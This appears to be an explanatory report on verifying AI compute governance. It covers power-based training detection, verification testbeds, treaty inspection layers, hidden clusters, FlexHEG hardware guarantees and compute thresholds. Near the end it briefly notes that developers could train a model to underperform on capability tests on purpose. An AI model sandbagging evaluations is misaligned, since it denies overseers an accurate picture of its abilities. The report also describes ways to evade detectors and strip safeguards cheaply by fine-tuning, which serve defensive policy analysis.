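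A meter for the whole building would be much easier to install than a sensor on every GPU. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated data to test whether such a meter could detect training. Chips that train a model together alternate between computing and exchanging results, roughly once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or heat up, and the detector tracks it with a method borrowed from sonar. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute observations, with a 1% false-alarm rate, and needed only two power readings a second.

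Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step worked against this detector. It hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87% of the runs over a full day. The variation also made the model learn less from each operation, so in small-scale tests the operator needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. A real data centre may be less orderly than the simulation, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

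| Study | What it measured | Hardware | Result without disguise | Hardest disguise or attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | 9 GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 43% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current | 1 H200 | 97% accuracy | 48% to 88% detected, at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Kimpson | Supply current | 1 H200 | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | None of one disguised run detected after training contaminated the reference |
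| Kimpson and colleagues | A building's power use | Simulation | At least 96% detected | 27% of five-minute observations, 87% of runs over a day |

### Lucid's testbed

Most of these methods have been through tests only by the people who designed them. Lucid plans to combine several and let independent attackers try to break them, at a government-funded European research institute that runs computing clusters. The first version will add monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100s each while they do real work. It is meant to support three claims:

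- where the computing takes place, using an identity anchored in the server's hardware
- how the operator uses the chips, by comparing a signed description of each job with power and network measurements
- which model the server has loaded, using attestation from its TEEs

A separate circuit board will start before the server, check the server's firmware and sign the power readings. Another computer in the cluster will compare all the evidence and produce a signed receipt. The third claim still depends on the chip makers, but Lucid hopes that if someone defeats one layer, another will catch them.

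Lucid builds the system and repairs it, while the institute runs the attacks and chooses them without showing Lucid the plan. They include swapping firmware chips, forging attestations, falsifying power readings and sending data out through hidden channels. Lucid has set targets for success:

- Estimates of computing from power use must be within 10% of H100 benchmarks.
- The system must detect GPUs that someone has moved without permission.
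- It must detect network traffic above the approved limits.
- Lucid must fix every flaw rated "high" or "critical" that the attackers find.

A 10% error would be enough to hide the training of the nine-billion-parameter model in the accounting example, so a method that met the power target could still miss significant hidden training. The comparison with benchmarks may also be easier than measuring a job designed to produce misleading meter readings.

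Lucid's announcement sets out an 18-month plan but no results. Lucid promises to publish the results even if the system fails, under rules agreed before testing starts. It acknowledges that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, that the system can't monitor undeclared chips, and that the system will limit side channels but not eliminate them. It says the system is not ready to verify a treaty.

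The engineering company Amodo Design, which provided the H200 for both current-sensor experiments, graded the field's progress in its *Verification SitRep*. According to Lucid's summary, the report finds significant progress on the algorithms for recomputation but much less on turning them into working systems. It rates the security of the recomputation servers, the installation of network taps, and physical security and audits as "not on track". Attack tests of recomputation had not started.

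## What regulators and treaty partners could verify

In the three-party test, everyone agrees on one job and one machine, but a regulator or treaty partner has to find out whether all of an operator's large AI jobs follow the rules, including any the operator would rather hide. Baker and colleagues divide this problem into parts that an inspector can check separately. They consider only jobs that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, because checking smaller jobs could intrude on smaller computing clusters and even home computers.

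### Four claims to check

The operator first declares which large groups of chips, or clusters, it owns and what it did with them. It submits sensitive material, such as weights, through a TEE or a secure cluster, so that the inspector can test it without keeping a copy. The inspector then checks four claims:

- The declared models and outputs really came from the declared work.
- They have the properties that the rules require, such as a passing score on a safety test.
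- The known clusters did no large job that the operator left out.
- The operator has no hidden clusters.

If all four claims are true, all of the operator's large-scale AI work followed the rules. An honest operator can still fail the safety-test claim, for example by declaring training data that contain prohibited biological sequences.

A cheater will attack whichever claim the inspector checks least well. If the inspector would catch a false training record 95% of the time but a hidden cluster only 20% of the time, the cheater will build a hidden cluster, and the whole system will be only about 20% effective. A cheater could also split a forbidden job between a known data centre and a hidden one, keeping each half below the size that counts as a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest halving that size for each separate check.

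### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers, three of them technical. Each layer covers all four claims, so a complete version of any one could verify compliance by itself.

| Claim | Features built into the chip | Network taps | Physical sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared work is accurate | Signed workload certificates | Compare traffic with the declared work | Recompute random samples |
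| It has the required properties | Run tests in a TEE | Run tests on separate trusted chips | Run tests on separate trusted chips |
| Known clusters are fully accounted for | Certificates the operator can't withhold | Look for unexplained traffic | Compare power use with the declared work |
| No hidden clusters exist | Chips that refuse forbidden work | Track every chip from factory to disposal | Servers that refuse forbidden work |

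The other layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence work, and each can address all four claims. In a formal whistleblower programme, employees could confidentially see some of what their employer had declared and meet inspectors regularly. An engineer who had worked on a job missing from the declaration could then notice the omission and report it.

These methods need no new hardware, so they could start first. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation. The published contributor lists name 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, and hiding a project of that size would require many people to keep quiet. But a state could give the forbidden work to a small, closely watched team, and Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of engineers such work requires.

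The layers also support each other. For example, tampering with a chip's security takes engineers, any of whom might reveal it. But the technical layers are less independent than they appear in the table. Locks that block forbidden work help only if someone has already found the chip factories and made sure that every new chip has one. Tracking chips until their disposal also starts at those factories.

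### Clusters that nobody enrolled

A chip produces an attestation quote only when someone requests one, so the inspector has to know that the chip exists. If an operator buys 10,000 GPUs through a front company and never registers them, the inspector receives no quotes from them. Even perfect quotes from every registered chip would not reveal the unregistered ones, because each quote describes only one machine.

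*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a similar gap inside known data centres. After an inspector has checked one confidential virtual machine, the hypervisor can start another beside it to run a different model, and neither can detect the other. If 1% of a data centre's 10,000 GPUs did hidden work at full speed, they could complete 10^24 operations in about 100 days, enough to reach the strict limit in one proposed treaty. At the more realistic speed assumed earlier for an H100, this would take about 290 days. Power sensors and network taps might reveal hidden work at a known site, but inspectors can't install them at undiscovered sites.

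*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a hidden site must be for searches to miss it. Data centres are detectable mainly by their cooling equipment.

| Size in H100s | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
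| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them. The figure comes from a single study of satellite images, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. If owners hide their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undetected clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

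Sales records are helpful but incomplete. Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It also searched for large data centres and located the buildings that house about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining chips, but would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

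A cluster of 10,000 H100s, which is at the edge of detection, could complete about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days if each chip ran at 4 × 10^14 operations a second. That is about three times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

### What the readiness ratings mean

Three taxonomies published in 2026 assess how close such methods are to use. Ansari's April paper rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms, mostly for overseeing training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) rates another 20 for inference. Both use the same four grades: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative.

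| Mechanism | April paper | September paper | What the ratings cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by a TEE | Requires R&D | Near-term | Large training runs in April, inference in September |
| Power monitoring | Deployable for rough estimates | Speculative | A whole site in April, each request in September |
| Classifying workloads | Deployable if the provider cooperates | Near-term | Outside readings in April, a model's internal logs in September |
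| Off-switch | Requires R&D | Deployable | A switch in the chip in April, a provider suspending its service in September |

Most of these ratings differ because the papers assess different things under similar names. The TEE ratings also differ because the April paper relies on a 2025 report that confidential GPUs could not yet work together. NVIDIA now supports protected groups of eight GPUs, which can run a large model for customers, but the largest training runs need thousands.

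In the September paper, "deployable" means only that a major provider already sells the underlying technology, even if a dishonest provider could cheat. Fifteen of the 20 inference mechanisms get this grade, but none is adequate against a powerful state that runs the model itself. They would therefore be much more useful to a regulator working with cooperative companies than to a treaty inspector. The ratings also depend heavily on one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven from the September paper, agreed with five, and rated the other two as less ready.

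Koopmanschap and Barten think existing methods can prevent violations at known sites, while Ansari finds that much of the hardware a treaty needs doesn't exist yet. The two assessments are compatible because Koopmanschap and Barten allow inspectors to shut down a site they cannot verify. A shutdown prevents violations but also stops lawful work, and most of the hardware that Ansari rates as unready is meant to let that work continue under supervision. Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment also leaves out commercial and political obstacles, and how rivals would check each other's enforcement.

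### How flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would work

One proposal would supply much of the missing hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe an approach known as FlexHEG, in a report commissioned by the UK research agency ARIA. It would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer seals an AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure, together with a separate "guarantee processor".
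2. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can keep a record of the work.
3. Guarantee processors on different chips identify themselves to each other and combine their records of a shared job.
4. They sign a summary, such as "this model took fewer than X operations to train", without revealing the exact number or the code.
5. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the signing key. It can also be set to destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.
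6. The guarantee processor has to install a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months, or it blocks the AI chip.
7. If the parties choose, the guarantee processor also enforces a set of rules. The power to change the rules could belong to the chip's owner, a group of states, or someone in between.

A GPU in confidential mode also signs evidence about itself, but its maker keeps parts of the design secret. The guarantee processor's design would be public, so that rival states could inspect it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers both retrofitted versions and versions built into new chips.

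Ansari's April paper compares FlexHEG with two other ways to count a chip's operations. One would scatter thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, but Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for protection against side channels. The other, which is the cheapest of the three, would reuse the performance counters that GPUs already have, but firmware can access them, so a determined cheater could probably falsify the count. FlexHEG puts its defences in one place, where they are easier to strengthen, but an attacker who breaks in there defeats them all. Nobody had built FlexHEG or the scattered blocks when Ansari reviewed them, and nobody knows how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through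 a guarantee processor.

### Hardware that reports and hardware that refuses

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^25 operations. Hardware that only reports computation would let a larger run finish, then sign the true total, and the other states would decide how to respond. Hardware that refuses to exceed the limit would stop the run at 10^25 operations.

Petrie and colleagues think refusal is useful where punishment does not deter, as with terrorists, who may not care about it, or powerful states, which can resist it. Refusal also helps with hidden clusters. A chip that needs a new licence every few months will stop when its licence expires, even if no inspector finds it. In one design Ansari describes, a GPU without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. However, a lock can't stop older chips made without one, or chips whose lock somebody has broken.

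Mistakes matter more when hardware acts on them automatically. For example, the classifier based on chips' own readings would wrongly flag some compliant chips. An inspector could investigate those chips while they kept working, but hardware that automatically enforced the classifier's result would shut them down.

Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the operator issues its own licences from a small, known set of chips. The inspector watches all communication with those chips to learn which clusters receive licences, but can't withhold a licence. The operator would have to reveal a hidden cluster to keep it running, and no foreign government could switch off the operator's hardware.

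The difference between reporting and refusing is less clear in FlexHEG because its updates are compulsory. Even with no other rules in place, whoever signs the updates could stop the chips by withholding one.

### The case for FlexHEG

*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, by Ammann and Dalrymple, compares the AI market to the used-car market before odometers, when buyers were reluctant to buy because they could not tell how far a car had been driven. Ammann and Dalrymple, who helped propose FlexHEG, argue that AI developers likewise need a way to prove claims about their models.

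They also expect it to allow wider exports. The United States restricts chip sales to whole countries, and Baker and colleagues note that this blocks harmless uses as well as military ones. If a chip could prove how its owner used it, the government could permit the sale and forbid only certain uses. A developer could also send its model abroad in a form that runs only on approved chips with its safeguards intact.

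Countries with few chips of their own might gain the most. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites data showing that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. Gomes argues that poorer countries need models they can download and run themselves, and that hardware safeguards are a better response to misuse than restricting those models. But many such models already run on ordinary computers, which would have no guarantee processor.

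Ammann and Dalrymple estimate that a public research programme could produce a mature prototype in three years for about $30 million. Getting the hardware into most data centres would take much longer. Ansari cites estimates that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Work that began in April 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and 2034. Governments can impose such a design only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari thinks this might end as early as 2032.

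Companies may develop some of the technology anyway. Gloria Z points out that Apple, Google, WhatsApp and others already use TEEs to sell private AI services, which need inspectable software and reliable attestation. But these companies have little commercial reason to protect the services against a hostile state with physical access to the machines, as a treaty would require.

### Objections and replies

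Whoever controls the licences could disable another country's research or economy. Ansari expects countries that import chips to reject this, because a few states, led by the United States, would hold that power. A government could also use the controls against its own critics, and large AI companies could lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

FlexHEG's designers would require several states to approve each rule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) also proposes a fallback set of rules that would act as a "bill of rights". The circuit that destroys a chip after tampering would be separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely.

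Shared control reduces the risk of abuse but creates a risk of deadlock. If every update needs unanimous approval, one state can stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie consider extending the life of the current update during a dispute. The chips would keep running, but any security flaw that the blocked update was meant to fix would remain.

The guarantee processor is also an attractive target, because it has access to everything the AI chip sends or receives and can stop the chip from working. States would worry about backdoors in its design. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest developing the design jointly or, if rivals can't cooperate, using two processors made by opposing blocs. The device would lock unless both processors gave the same output. Neither bloc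 could then secretly approve a forbidden job, but either could disable the device by making its own processor give a different output.

Inspectors would also test finished devices for signs of tampering during manufacture. If they examine one device in every 1,000 and the test always detects tampering, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 0.1% chance of finding the compromised device if there is just one. A secret training run needs many compromised devices, so sampling has a good chance of exposing it. Stealing a model may take only one, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, and sampling would almost certainly miss it.

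The enclosure would also have to withstand attacks by states, and researchers have extracted keys from today's servers with cheap equipment. Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions may not be secure enough. Gloria Z thinks the hardest problem is trusting whoever makes or certifies the chips' keys, which a public design alone would not solve.

### What a verified compute total is worth

Many proposed rules depend on how many operations a developer used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25. A US executive order required reports above 10^26 until it was revoked in January 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten list four treaty proposals with absolute limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27.

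Better algorithms weaken such thresholds. Ansari's April paper explains that developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of ability, so a model with dangerous abilities may eventually fall below a fixed limit. It also cites an argument that efficient models anyone can download have already made the EU's threshold obsolete.

Hidden clusters make this problem worse. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to complete 10^26 operations. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that continues, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 2.8 × 10^24 two years from now. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, small enough to hide in an ordinary building, could complete that many operations in about 80 days.

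This calculation covers only the final training run. The experiments that lead to better algorithms can also take a lot of computing, and Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of restricting those experiments. A secret programme would need a larger cluster if it did its own research, but might not if it copied published or stolen methods.

Developers can also stay below a threshold without hiding anything. Ansari describes several ways to do this:

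- A developer can fine-tune an existing model, which usually takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it.
- It can train a large model, never release it, and use its outputs to teach a smaller one.
- It can let a model do more work on each question after training. Ansari gives an illustration in which this cuts the training needed for a given ability from 10^26 operations to 10^24.

Some dangerous changes to a model take almost no computation. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

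A verified compute total is still useful for deciding which models to test and whether an operator has accounted for its chips. Without one, a regulator has to trust the developer's own figure.

Testing a model's abilities is more direct, and a TEE can prove that the test took place. But a developer could train the model to do badly on purpose. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem, and say it is also very difficult to check for such training while keeping the developer's methods private.

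### Rules in force and the Manchester Compact

Ansari's April review finds that the EU, the United States and the UK all relied on developers to report their own training totals. None had an independent technical way to check the reports, so none of the training-compute rules in the review required hardware attestation. Ansari's September paper adds that the thresholds impose no obligations on inference. The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check, but it is not yet law. NVIDIA's monitoring requirement for overseas cloud companies is a company policy.

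On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, which announced plans for an international agreement. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek this "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. According to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill.

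"Independent checks" could range from reading a company's safety reports to attesting every chip in a data centre. FlexHEG would not be ready by 2027, so checks that began then would have to use existing methods, such as site inspections, whistleblower programmes, and joint tests like the Gemini pilot. These could support claims about declared models and known data centres, but finding hidden clusters would depend largely on intelligence agencies, satellite images and people willing to report them.
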